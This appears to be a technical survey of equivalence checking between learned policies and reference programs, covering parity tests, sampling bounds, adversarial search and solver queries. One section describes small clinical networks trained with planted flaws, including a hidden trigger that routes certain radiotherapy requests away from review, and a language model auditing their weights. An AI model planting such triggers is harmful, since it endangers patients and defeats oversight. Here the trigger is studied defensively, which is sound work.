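*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) describes an unusually strict comparison. Craftax is a survival game with randomly generated worlds, nine floors and up to 100,000 actions per game. Coding agents had written a policy for it in C, with its own memory of maps and resources. Gallego then had agents write a faster version in C++, followed by a version that separated general game knowledge from strategy so that agents could write new strategies for other goals.

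Every change had to pass a parity check. The harness ran the reference policy once on a fixed set of worlds and recorded each action and a label for the skill that produced it. It then ran the candidate on the same worlds from the beginning. A world failed at the first action or label that differed, or if the two games had different lengths. The game engine is deterministic once the world's seed is fixed, so two policies that agree on every decision visit the same states.

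The agents could run the check on 64 development worlds. Another 256 worlds stayed hidden from them and were used only to confirm merged results. This guards against changes that work only on the worlds the agents can see.

For the port, two agents first made the C program 3.9 times faster. Recompiling it as C++ brought no further gain, so three more agents worked separately on speed, memory use and compile-time checks. Another agent combined the speed and memory improvements, and the result was 4.9 times faster than the original. The port took about four hours.

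To separate the strategy, one agent designed a language for strategy rules, and three others moved the routines for supplies, combat and planning into it. The finished strategy had 149 ordered rules. A version that interpreted these rules as it ran took 19.7 microseconds per decision, compared with 9.4 for the C++ program. Compiling the rules reduced this to 9.5 microseconds.

Both versions matched the C++ program's action and skill label in all 15,564,565 decisions. Before these runs, the harness filled the program's scratch memory with junk values to expose any decision that depended on leftover data. The result for the tested worlds doesn't depend on a tolerance or on an average that could hide a bad run. Gallego describes parity as an empirical check on held-out worlds, which is fair, since the versions could still differ from the program in other worlds.

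### Translating whole environments

The reference can also be the environment in which policies train. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent rewrite slow simulators to run faster. They call two environments equivalent if any seed and sequence of actions produces identical observations, rewards and endings in both. For physics simulators, they allow small numerical differences. They could not test every sequence, so they used four levels of checks:

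1. Component tests check each translated part separately.
2. Interaction tests check that the parts work together.
3. Rollout comparisons run whole episodes in both environments with the same seeds and actions, and compare every step.
4. Policy transfer trains a policy in one environment and scores it in both.

When a check fails at any level, the agent repairs the code. The lower levels matter because an error in a long run is hard to locate. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to produce a working translation in 42 attempts with only rollout comparisons, because it could not trace the failures to faults such as a wrong sign in a force calculation. Component tests caught these faults immediately, and with all the checks in place the agent needed five attempts. For the simple game Pong, the agent succeeded with rollouts alone in 15 attempts, compared with 13 with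 all the checks. In the largest translation, a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of source code, component tests caught 68 per cent of the bugs, interaction tests 24 per cent and rollouts 8 per cent.

Karten and colleagues report that all five translations passed every level. Each passed the rollout comparison on 100 episodes, with exact matches for the four games and a tolerance of 0.001 for HalfCheetah. The policy-transfer results were as follows, with win rates for the last two environments and average total rewards for the others:

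| Environment | Policy trained in | Score in translation | Score in reference | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | reference | 28.01 | 28.04 | 1.0 |
| Pong | translation | 28.23 | 28.22 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | reference | 1,398 | 1,389 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | translation | 1,026 | 1,133 | 100 |
| Game Boy emulator | reference | 12.01 | 11.99 | 0.5 |
| Game Boy emulator | translation | 12.06 | 12.06 | 0.5 |
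| Pokémon battles | reference | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.02 |
| Pokémon battles | translation | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.02 |
| Pokémon card game | reference | 0.575 | 0.543 | 0.05 |
| Pokémon card game | translation | 0.583 | 0.558 | 0.05 |

One HalfCheetah result doesn't support the claim of equivalence. Karten and colleagues used a statistical test that declares two scores equivalent only if it can rule out a difference of 100 points or more in either direction. The policies trained in the translation scored 107 points apart in the two environments, yet they mark the pair as equivalent. Scores also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 500 to 640. The rollout comparison is better evidence for this translation.

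Policy transfer has a more general limit. It compares outcomes, so it can miss a translation error in a part of the game that the trained policy never uses. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger policy could reach states that their policies missed, and suggest repeating the test as policies improve.

Lehmann also had to compare simulators, because the game source code given to the language models had to leave out the solvers and the levels reserved for testing. Lehmann redacted each simulator and checked that the new version reproduced the original frame for frame, over 525,000 steps on the remaining levels, with action sequences including both random ones and solutions.

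Two AI agents also reviewed the redacted code. They found leaks or broken code in 18 of the 20 game families, all of which Lehmann corrected before the main study. Some of the files still contained solvers. An unused solver changes no frame, so comparing frames could not have revealed it, and a separate check was needed to find out whether the files gave away answers.

### What it means to trust the reference

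People often treat a passed equivalence check as evidence that the copy is correct. The full argument is:

1. In every state within some range, the learned policy acts as the reference program does.
2. In every one of those states, the reference program acts correctly.
3. Therefore, the learned policy acts correctly in those states.

If a learned policy behaves like the reference program, and the reference behaves acceptably, then the policy does too. An equivalence check supports only the first premise. The claim that the reference behaves acceptably needs separate evidence, such as a proof, a safety analysis or a long record of use in the same conditions.

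Bugs in the reference make the second premise false. The Craftax policy beats the final boss in only about 28 per cent of games, and a perfect port fails in all the same games. The agents working on the port also reported four bugs in the program. None affected its normal play, so the parity check would have passed a copy whether or not it reproduced them.

When a bug in the reference does affect behaviour, a copy that corrects it fails the check. The braking program collides from (18, 5, 0), as described earlier. A copy that braked there and kept braking would stop at a gap of 8, but the harness would report that safer action as a counterexample. If the aim is a correct program, it is better to fix the reference before comparing. If other software depends on the old behaviour, the copy may have to keep the bug.

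Sometimes the reference has no correct action to copy. The braking rules cover speeds from 0 to 9. Suppose the reference program, written in C, stores its thresholds in a table with ten entries, and a faulty sensor reports a speed of 10. The program reads past the end of the table. C doesn't define what happens next, so two compilers may produce programs that act differently. The tester has to exclude such inputs from the claim or decide what the program should do with them. Gallego's parity check uses junk values to address a related problem, decisions that depend on whatever happens to be in memory.

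The reference may also be newly written. Karten and colleagues had no existing simulator of the Pokémon card game to translate, so they collected the rules from official web pages, built a Python version and had the agent translate that. If the Python version implemented a rule incorrectly, an exact translation would repeat the error and still pass the comparison. Component tests and a check of the rules caught an early attempt at the translation that used rules from a different card game.

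The harness can be wrong too. Lehmann found that 11 of 60 networks written by language models changed some decisions when run at a common lower-precision setting for graphics processors. One program for running the networks in batches produced scores that were off by as much as 10.6. Such errors can make a faithful copy look wrong, and a tester who investigates the disagreement may find the cause.

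An error that affects both policies in the same way is more dangerous, because it can hide a real disagreement. Suppose the braking harness always passes b = 0 to both policies. They then use the same threshold at every speed and agree on all 1,000 combinations of gap and speed. The check passes, although in real use the learned policy collides from (47, 9, 0). More runs with the same harness wouldn't help. One safeguard is to plant a known defect and see whether the harness detects it. Here, a copy that always ignored the flag would also pass, so the tester would know that the harness was at fault.

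## Testing on sampled states

Once the harness works, the tester has to choose which states or runs to compare. The simplest method is to draw them at random. A single disagreement shows that the policies do not agree exactly. If the policies agree on every sample, the tester has to work out how often a faulty policy would have passed the same test.

### What n agreeing samples show

Let p be the probability that a random draw lands on a disagreement. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss with probability

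(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the policies disagree in 1 per cent of draws, the chance of finding no disagreement is 37 per cent with 100 samples and 5 per cent with 300.

To get an upper bound on p, the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing and solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n. For 100 clean samples, the exact bound is 2.95 per cent and the approximation is 3 per cent.

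A policy with a disagreement rate above the bound would fail this test at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular policy's rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common faulty policies are among those tested. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so if the policy and the program disagree on 0.4 per cent of states, a tester needs as many draws for 2,000 states as for 2 billion.

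The bound requires independent draws and a fixed policy, and it applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Consecutive steps of a run are not independent. Suppose a defect makes every action wrong in 3 per cent of runs, and a tester compares 50 random runs of 20 steps each. There is a 22 per cent chance that none of the 50 runs shows the defect. A tester who then counted the steps as 1,000 independent samples would report a bound of 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. It is safer to count runs. Gallego's Craftax port matched its reference in over 15 million decisions, but the independent units are the game worlds. If the 256 hidden worlds are a random sample, finding no mismatches in them gives a bound of about 1.2 per cent of worlds.

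Reusing the old samples after repairing the policy violates the second condition. Suppose a tester draws 748 states of the braking controller, the developer patches each state that fails, and the tester runs the same 748 again. The second test is certain to pass, but on average the sample includes only 2.5 of the eight disagreements, so more than five remain.

The choice of distribution can hide a defect completely. In the braking example, a run reaches the faulty state (39, 8, 1) only through (47, 9, 0). Because the gap never grows, a tester who drew only starting states with gaps below 47 would never find a disagreement, however many runs they compared.

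### Angluin's substitute for a perfect check

A repair loop would ideally use a check that either confirms agreement or returns a counterexample. In learning theory, such a check is called an *equivalence query*. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that identify an unknown set by proposing candidates. If a candidate is wrong, the learner receives an element that belongs to one set but not the other. For the braking controller, the unknown set contains the states where the reference program brakes, and the candidate contains those where the learned policy brakes. The possible counterexamples are the eight states where they differ.

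Catshoek (2021) notes in *Exploiting structure in counterexamples to speed up equivalence checking* that nobody has a perfect equivalence check for a real system, so testing has to approximate one. Angluin's substitute draws random elements, each labeled with the correct answer. The learner uses an element that contradicts the candidate as the counterexample, and stops if none does. This gives a weaker guarantee than a real equivalence query. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final candidate disagrees with the target on at most a share ε of the distribution.

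Each round gives a faulty candidate another chance to pass by luck, so later rounds need more samples. Angluin's method allows an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which add up to at most δ. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, give the resulting number of samples for round i as

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

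With ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.05, the first round needs 923 samples, the tenth 2,482 and the hundredth 18,078. Yarullin and Obiedkov show that allowing δ/(i(i + 1)) in round i also keeps the total within δ. The tenth round then needs 1,925 samples and the hundredth 3,055. Both methods use fresh samples in every round, which avoids retesting a repaired policy on the states that guided its repair.

Angluin also gives an example of how much weaker the sampled guarantee is. The unknown set contains a single string of n binary digits. If sampling never produces that string, the learner may propose any other string it hasn't seen. The proposal is wrong, but it still counts as approximately correct because both strings are rare. For a controller, an error in a rare state might cause a collision.

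### How many draws the braking defect takes

The number of draws needed to find the braking defect depends on what the tester draws:

| Draw | Share that reveals a disagreement | Draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 2,000 states | 8 in 2,000 (0.4 per cent) | 748 |
| One of the 2,000 states, counting only the reachable disagreement | 1 in 2,000 (0.05 per cent) | 5,990 |
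| One of the 1,000 permitted starts, followed by a run of 20 steps | 30 in 1,000 (3 per cent) | 99 |

Sampling states is a poor way to find the disagreement that matters in use. A tester would need 5,990 random draws, about three times the number of states, because the same state can be drawn more than once. Sampling whole runs takes only 99 draws, because 30 different starts lead to the same faulty state. But each run involves up to 20 comparisons, so 99 runs may take as many as 1,980 comparisons.

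Comparing all 2,000 states takes about the same effort as sampling and finds all eight disagreements. A tester who samples at random without repeats needs 624 states for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight. There is no good reason to sample for a controller this small, but sampling becomes useful when there are too many states to list.

### Clinical networks with planted flaws

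In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested small networks in which they had planted flaws. The networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans for head-and-neck cancer. Each request consists of eight values, mostly radiation doses in gray (Gy) and volumes in cubic centimetres (cc). Each network either passes a request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist.

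A written protocol requires escalation if any of four rules applies:

- The dose meant to cover the tumour target is above the cap for its hottest spot.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the target to respect the jawbone's dose limit.
- The dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- A goal names a structure that is missing from the patient's data.

The protocol could be written as code, so it served as an exact reference program. The main set had 21 networks with 433 parameters each, three for each of seven conditions. Four conditions were confounds, in which one rule never applied alone during training. For example, whenever the jawbone rule applied, the hot-spot rule applied too, so a network could get every training case right without learning the jawbone rule. In the fifth condition, the training labels shifted the spinal cord threshold by 3 Gy. In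 the sixth, the labels assigned requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cc, which created a hidden trigger. The seventh condition had no planted flaw.

In an earlier pilot, four networks trained on data with the jawbone confound missed every request in which only the jawbone rule applied, but decided all other kinds of request in the test set correctly. On test cases with the same confound as the training data, this flaw causes no disagreements, so no number of samples would reveal it.

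For the main test, Nusrat and Nusrat used three pools: 18,000 requests from nine realistic families, 400,000 drawn uniformly over the permitted ranges, and 17,281 from inside the trigger window. After they removed requests close to a threshold, 416,809 remained. Running all 21 networks on the 399,528 requests outside the window took 0.4 seconds. The last column below applies the sampling formula to their error counts:

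| Networks | Errors in 399,528 requests | Random requests for a 95 per cent chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Confound or shifted threshold | 10,523 to 76,876 | 15 to 113 |
| Hidden trigger | 354 to 473 | 2,529 to 3,380 |
| No planted flaw | 0 to 3 | about 399,000 or more |

Only about 1 in 400 uniform requests falls inside the trigger window, because the window covers 4 cc of a 320 cc range and a fifth of uniform requests have a missing structure. A tester would need 1,197 uniform draws for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such request. In the pool that sampled the window directly, the three trigger networks were wrong in 58 to 96 per cent of the cases where no other rule applied. Nusrat and Nusrat could build that pool only because they knew where they had put the trigger. The trigger networks made fewer errors outside the window, but still enough to distinguish them from the healthy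 networks. A cleaner trigger might not cause such errors.

### Reading the weights instead of sampling

The study's main purpose was to see whether a language model could find these flaws without any tests. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, received the protocol and a network's weights, but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with a confound or a shifted threshold but only one of the three with a trigger. For the shifted thresholds, it calculated where individual units switch on. In healthy networks, the units that compare the spinal cord's limit with the achievable dose switch on almost as soon as the limit is too low, but in the shifted ones they switch on about 2.5 Gy later.

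The model did not rely on the protocol alone. In three attempts without the weights, it flagged the jawbone rule as a possible flaw each time, but predicted that the network would escalate too often when it actually escalated too rarely. However, simple statistics on the weights found the same 15 flaws without a language model, though Nusrat and Nusrat had chosen these statistics knowing which types of flaw to look for.

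Black-box testing was faster. The same language model, without the weights, could choose up to 150 test requests and see the network's score for each. In two to three minutes per network, it found each of the four kinds of confound and the shifted threshold in one network, and correctly judged one healthy network. Random requests might have done nearly as well on these flaws, because even for the confound or shifted network with the fewest errors, 150 draws from the test pool would include at least one error 98 per cent of the time. The model also found one of the three triggers, but the window it described was 4.5 times too wide. Its claim met the study's standard only because the test pool contained so many requests from the real window.

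The language model had more trouble confirming that a network was healthy than finding a flaw. It examined five healthy networks, some of them twice, and cleared only two without being pressed for an answer. It cleared a third tentatively after running out of time, wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Software safety filters interrupted many of these audits, which may have made the results worse. Even so, the method is of little use for approving networks, because it often fails to recognise correct ones.

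### Repairs and their side effects

The language model also edited the weights, and all 16 repairs of the flaws it had identified worked. Nusrat and Nusrat compared them with fine-tuning, which continued each network's training on 200,000 requests labelled by the protocol. The table counts previously correct decisions that became wrong, out of 416,809:

| Repair | Networks repaired | Parameters changed, of 433 | Correct decisions made wrong |
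|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by the language model | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53, median 3 | 0 in 14 repairs; 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning at a constant rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Fine-tuning took at most about three seconds and repaired the trigger networks too, though it had the advantage of training on cases that each network got wrong. The language model's edits were much smaller, so a physicist could inspect them. But edits based on a wrong diagnosis caused new errors. One edit failed to remove a trigger, and the network then sent 1,181 requests to automated planning that it had rightly escalated before. Another edit, prompted by the false alarm on a healthy network, made 2,018 decisions wrong.

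Some successful repairs depended on the precision of the arithmetic. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit floating point, a format that computers use to run networks quickly. In most of these cases the score became undefined and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those it should have escalated. A test at full precision doesn't reveal this failure, however many requests it uses.

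The pilot repairs also had side effects that a random sample missed. None of 190,778 uniformly sampled requests changed from right to wrong after the edits, which gives an upper bound of about 16 such changes per million requests. When Nusrat and Nusrat searched another 24.7 million requests, they found between 1 and 16 such changes for each network, a rate of less than one per million and so within the bound.

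These were small networks with four exact rules, and none in the main set had more than one planted flaw. Nusrat and Nusrat expect that a formal verifier would probably do better than a language model on networks of this size. Their comparison of the two kinds of testing is more widely useful. A reference program that can label any request makes large random tests easy to run, but the tester still has to sample the region where the flaw lies.

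### Why an average can hide disagreement in ACAS Xu

The aircraft system ACAS Xu shows what an average can conceal. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, took five of its 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, and compared their advisories with the lookup tables. They kept the states where the table advises "clear of conflict" apart from those where it advises a turn:

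| Previous-advisory group | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76 per cent | 57.44 per cent |
| 2 | 96.58 per cent | 69.95 per cent |
| 3 | 92.30 per cent | 68.53 per cent |
| 4 | 98.54 per cent | 59.58 per cent |
| 5 | 98.22 per cent | 59.87 per cent |

States that are clear of conflict take up a large part of the table, so they dominate any average over all states. Suppose they make up 95 per cent. The first network's overall agreement would then be

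0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44 = 95.7 per cent.

A policy that never advised a turn would score 95 per cent on the same measure. Half of the network's disagreements would fall in the 5 per cent of states where the aircraft needs to turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the regions. Regions clear of conflict are large and uniform, while those where the aircraft needs to turn are narrow, with complex borders where a small change in the state changes the advisory.

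The agreement on turns is much lower than the developers had reported. In an earlier design, Julian and colleagues used a single network, which reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of each type of turn advisory when trained with their asymmetric loss and 72 to 74 per cent when trained with ordinary squared error. The different network design may account for some of the gap, but the tables may differ as well. Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million states, while Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million each. The title of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) also describes the networks as copies of an early prototype. If the tables changed after training, some of the disagreement comes from comparing the networks with tables they weren't trained to copy.

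A low agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. When the reference program advises a strong left turn, the rate drops by the same amount whether the policy advises a weak left turn or no turn. A tester could tell these errors apart by reporting results separately for each pair of program and policy advisories.

### Sampling by group and near boundaries

*Stratified sampling* divides the states into groups and draws from each one separately. The tester can then bound the disagreement rate in each group, so frequent disagreement in a small dangerous region isn't hidden by an average over all states. Drug-safety researchers do the same with patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, for example, applies the 3/n rule to age and gender subgroups. Each group needs enough samples of its own, however. If a test of 1,000 random ACAS Xu states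 contained 50 that needed a turn, agreement on all 50 would still allow a disagreement rate of nearly 6 per cent in states that need a turn.

Having many groups also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. The braking controller has 20 combinations of speed and flag. To be 95 per cent confident that all 20 bounds hold, the tester can allow each an error probability of only 0.25 per cent, which raises each bound from about 3/n to about 6/n.

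Dividing the draws equally among the 20 groups barely reduces the number needed to find the braking defect. The tester needs 37 draws from each group, or 740 in total, compared with 748 without strata. Putting more draws where errors are likely helps more. If the tester suspects the two highest speeds after braking, 74 draws from those two groups give a 95 per cent chance of finding a disagreement.

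*Boundary sampling* concentrates on states near the points where the reference program changes its action. In the braking example, the tester can read these thresholds from the source code. For each speed and flag, they test the last gap at which the program brakes and the first at which it does not. This takes only 40 comparisons and is certain to find the defect, which shows up at (42, 8, 1) and (51, 9, 1). Neither state is reachable, but both lead the tester to the wrong threshold that causes the collision from (47, 9, 0).

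A tolerance around the thresholds can undo this advantage. Nusrat and Nusrat ignored disagreements within 0.3 Gy or 0.3 cc of a threshold, which makes sense if differences that small don't matter clinically. If the braking test ignored gaps within 3 units of the reference program's thresholds, it would exclude all eight disagreements and the defective controller would pass.

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to boundary tests, because the tester chose the states instead of drawing them at random. If all 40 comparisons agree, the result covers only those 40 states. A learned policy can also have boundaries that the reference program lacks. No rule in the radiotherapy protocol changes at a target volume of 212 or 216 cc, so a tester using the protocol to choose boundary states would have had no reason to look there for the trigger.

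## Searching for states where the policies disagree

Boundary sampling works through a fixed list of states. An adversarial search chooses where to look next, using what it has learned about the two policies from their scores, their code or earlier runs. The main kinds of search need different access, and an empty result means more for some than for others:

| Search | What the tester needs | What it means if the search finds nothing |
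|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on a disagreement score | The network's weights, and inputs that can change smoothly | No climb from the chosen starting points reached a disagreement |
| Black-box optimisation | The ability to run both policies in chosen states, preferably with scores | No state tried was a disagreement |
| Coverage-guided mutation | A simulator that can start from chosen states | No run tried contained a disagreement |
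| Tree search | A simulator that can save states and list everything that could happen next | The policies agree in the explored states, which is a proof if those are all the reachable states |
| Solver query | The full code and weights of both policies, in a form the solver accepts | The policies agree in every state covered by the query, if the solver shows that it has no solution |

### Climbing a disagreement score

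The first two searches give each state a number that rises as the policies get closer to disagreeing, and then look for states with higher numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduces a gradient method for comparing image classifiers:

1. Start with an image that every network puts in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network at random. The score is the other networks' total confidence in c, minus a weighted share of the chosen network's confidence in c.
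3. Compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score.
4. Adjust the gradient to rule out unrealistic changes, and move the image a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat until the networks disagree.

A second part of the score rewards images that activate neurons earlier tests left inactive.

This requires every model to be differentiable, so that a small change in the input produces a measurable change in the output. A reference program made of if-statements isn't differentiable, but the tester can still use the network's gradient by holding the program's current action fixed and changing the state until the network prefers a different action. The tester then runs the program in the new state to see whether its action has changed too.

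Black-box optimisation doesn't need gradients. It tries many variations of an input and keeps those with the best scores. To compare two classifiers N and N′, *SINVAD* (2020) multiplies its search score by

2 + N(i)[c] − N′(i)[c],

where N(i)[c] is the score that N gives class c on image i, and c is the class that N′ chose for the original image. Adding 2 keeps the factor positive. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and alters the best inputs found so far. It produced four times as many inputs on which two networks differed as an existing method did with the same budget. Both methods search the settings of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the images they find are usually plausible. A tester of controllers can get a similar benefit by searching over permitted starts, so that every state the search finds is reachable.

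### When the score gives no direction

Suppose a search scores a state 1 if the two policies choose different actions there and 0 if they choose the same one. In the braking example, 1,992 of the 2,000 states score 0. If the search can change the gap or speed by 1, or flip the flag, only 24 of those states are one change away from a disagreement. From the other 1,968, every change leaves the score at 0, so the search can only pick a change at random.

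If the tester can see the numbers behind each decision, they can use a better score. Software testers call one version *branch distance*: how far a value is from making a condition true or false. Let R be the largest gap at which the reference program brakes at a given speed and flag, and let C be the same threshold for the learned policy. Then

L = max(0, g − R) + max(0, C − g + 1)

is 0 exactly when the reference program brakes and the learned policy does not. In the state (70, 8, 1), R is 42 and C is 38, so L is 28. Each reduction of the gap by 1 lowers L by 1, and the search reaches the disagreement at (42, 8, 1) in 28 steps. Swapping R and C gives the score for the opposite error.

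A network's score margin works in the same way. If the reference program brakes in two states, and the network scores braking above not braking by 5 in the first and by 1 in the second, the second state is probably closer to a disagreement.

Such a score leads the search to a boundary, but the policies may agree on that boundary. At speed 5 with b = 1, both policies brake at gaps up to 21. At (21, 5, 1), L is 1, and no single change to the gap, speed or flag reduces it. A search that only accepts improvements stops there, even though the policies disagree at speeds 8 and 9. The usual remedy is to restart from many states.

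*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) scores whole runs by *robustness*, which is roughly how far a run is from breaking a written requirement, with a negative value for a violation. It uses reinforcement learning to train other road users, such as the car in front, to lower this value while obeying limits on how they may drive. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, robustness counts a near miss as progress. The method tests a policy against a requirement, but a tester with a reference program could instead score the distance between the policy's trace and the program's.

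Another option is to learn the score. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes two methods, STARLA and Indago, that train a model to predict whether a run will fail. Both need runs already labelled as passes or failures, which may be hard to collect if the policy rarely fails.

### Boundary search in the braking example

A tester who has the source code can test the boundaries directly. The 40 boundary comparisons described earlier tested each of the reference program's two thresholds, D(v) + 2 and D(v) + 6, only with its own flag value. But a copy might apply the wrong threshold, so it is better to test both thresholds with both flag values. At each speed and flag value, the tester compares the policies at gaps of D(v) + 2, D(v) + 3, D(v) + 6 and D(v) + 7.

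This takes 80 comparisons and finds four disagreements: (39, 8, 1), (42, 8, 1), (48, 9, 1) and (51, 9, 1). The smaller test found only (42, 8, 1) and (51, 9, 1), so it missed (39, 8, 1), the one reachable disagreement. If the tester makes the 80 comparisons in random order, finding the first disagreement takes 16 comparisons on average, compared with 222 when drawing from all 2,000 states without repeats.

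A tester who can run the policies but not read them can use repeated halving to find the gap at which each one stops braking. At a given speed and flag, searching the 100 possible gaps takes at most seven calls to a policy. Doing this for both policies at all 20 combinations of speed and flag takes at most 280 calls, compared with 4,000 to run both in every state. But halving is reliable only if a policy switches just once as the gap grows. If the copy also failed to brake at one isolated small gap, the search could easily miss it.

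### Mutating starts and following coverage

Fuzzing, a common software testing method, runs a program on large numbers of slightly altered inputs. For a policy, the input is usually a start state. *MDPFuzz* (2021) draws a set of permitted starts, called seeds, and repeatedly picks one, changes it slightly, checks that the result is still permitted and runs the policy from there. It picks promising seeds more often, judging them by the rewards from their runs and by whether those runs visited unfamiliar states. The second criterion is a form of *coverage*, which measures how much of the possible behaviour the tests have exercised.

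*MDPFuzz* looks for failures of a single policy. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, run two policies from each altered start, the one under test and a *challenger* trained on recordings of its runs. They report a problem whenever the challenger earns more reward. The chance of picking a seed again is proportional to

E = αD + βA + λ(1 − I),

where α, β and λ are weights. D measures how unfamiliar the visited states are, A grows exponentially with the challenger's lead in reward, and I is the share of regions visited by the tested policy that the challenger also visits. Runs that are new, costly or unlike the challenger's therefore get more attention.

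In two-hour searches by He and colleagues across five simulated control tasks, the best type of challenger beat the tested policy from an average of about 2,518 starts per task. That number overstates how many different problems the searches found. In one task, 3,752 reports came from 58 small regions of the start space. The searches also counted any lead in reward, however small. For an equivalence check, the tester would use the reference program as the challenger and compare actions instead of rewards.

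Coverage guidance may not help much. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2025), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, compared *MDPFuzz* with a version without coverage guidance, and the version without it did better in most cases. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks. Random testing was competitive on simple tasks, but guided search mattered more on complex ones. *MDPFuzz* found the most crashes, but fuzzers designed for exploration found more varied ones.

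The braking example shows one way coverage can fail. Suppose the fuzzer records which combinations of speed, flag and reference action its runs have visited. Runs that start at speed 9 with a gap of 9 to 47 brake at once and arrive at speed 8 with b = 1 and a gap of 1 to 39. The reference program brakes in all 39 states, so the first one visited covers the combination and the others add no coverage. The policies disagree only at a gap of 39, and coverage does not guide the fuzzer towards that state.

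An altered start might be impossible for any policy, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. In an equivalence check, the reference program can be the second policy, and a crash doesn't count if the reference program also crashes from that start.

### Tree search and solver queries

A tree search works through the states that the reference program can reach:

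1. Put the permitted starts on a list.
2. Take a state from the list and compare the two policies' actions there. Stop if they differ.
3. Apply the reference program's action and work out every state that could follow, including the effects of random events and other players' moves.
4. Add any new states to the list and return to step 2.

If there are too many states to search them all, the order matters. Taking the deepest state first reaches long runs quickly, while taking the shallowest first finds the shortest counterexample. In the braking example, nothing outside the reference program affects what happens next, so each state has only one successor. The search needs at most 1,182 comparisons to cover every reachable state, and it finds the disagreement at (39, 8, 1). Once a developer has corrected that state, the same search would end with an empty list, proving that the two policies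 agree in every permitted run. In a game with two possible events at each step, a search 30 steps deep could have to cover over a billion states.

A solver query doesn't run the policies at all. The tester writes both as mathematical constraints on the same state, adds the requirement that their actions differ, and asks for a solution. At speed 8 with b = 1, the constraints reduce to

g ≤ 42 and g > 38,

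so the solver could return any gap from 39 to 42. By adding a constraint that rules out each answer and asking again, the tester gets all eight disagreements. The ninth query has no solution, which proves that there are no others.

The solver may return unreachable states unless the tester describes which states are reachable. The constraints could also misrepresent a policy, so the tester should run both real policies on every state the solver returns. If the solver runs out of time, the verdict is UNKNOWN.

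### Beacon: an error that random play almost never reaches

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tests how well these searches find an error hidden deep in a game. The copies of the game are *code world models*, programs in which a language model has written out the rules so that a planner can search for good moves. Developers typically accept such a model if it matches the real game on a sample of random play-throughs.

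Skilled players reach different positions than random players do. In one board game, Aguilar Martín added a rule that gives victory to the player with more material if the game reaches its move limit. The rule decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A check of 40 random games therefore has a 36 per cent chance of including none that the rule decides. Some game models that a language model wrote from incomplete rules passed such a check. A hand-built equivalent of these models won 40.4 per cent of games against the correct model, compared with 49.5 per cent when the correct model played itself.

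Beacon is a smaller game, built to make this gap as wide as possible. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. They take turns for T rounds, and a player of type t who has made k safe moves must play (k + t) mod 2. The other move loses immediately. A single safe move reveals a player's type. In a final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player wins by guessing right when the opponent guesses wrong. Otherwise the game is a draw.

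Players who know their own type always survive to the final round. Two players who move at random survive only if they choose correctly on all 2T moves, which happens with probability (1/2)²ᵀ, or 1 in 65,536 when T = 8.

Aguilar Martín built the faulty model by hand. The part that works out the opponent's type is correct until the final round, where it gives the opposite answer. In 1,200 games against the correct model, it lost every time, while the correct model drew all 1,200 games against itself. Three checks of the faulty model gave these results:

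| Check | What it covered | Mismatches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2,000 random games | 0 in 8,156 | accepted |
| Random play with one reference game | 1,999 random games and 1 played with the correct model | 4 in 8,190 | rejected |
| Tree search, deepest states first | 17 states | 2 in 34 | rejected |

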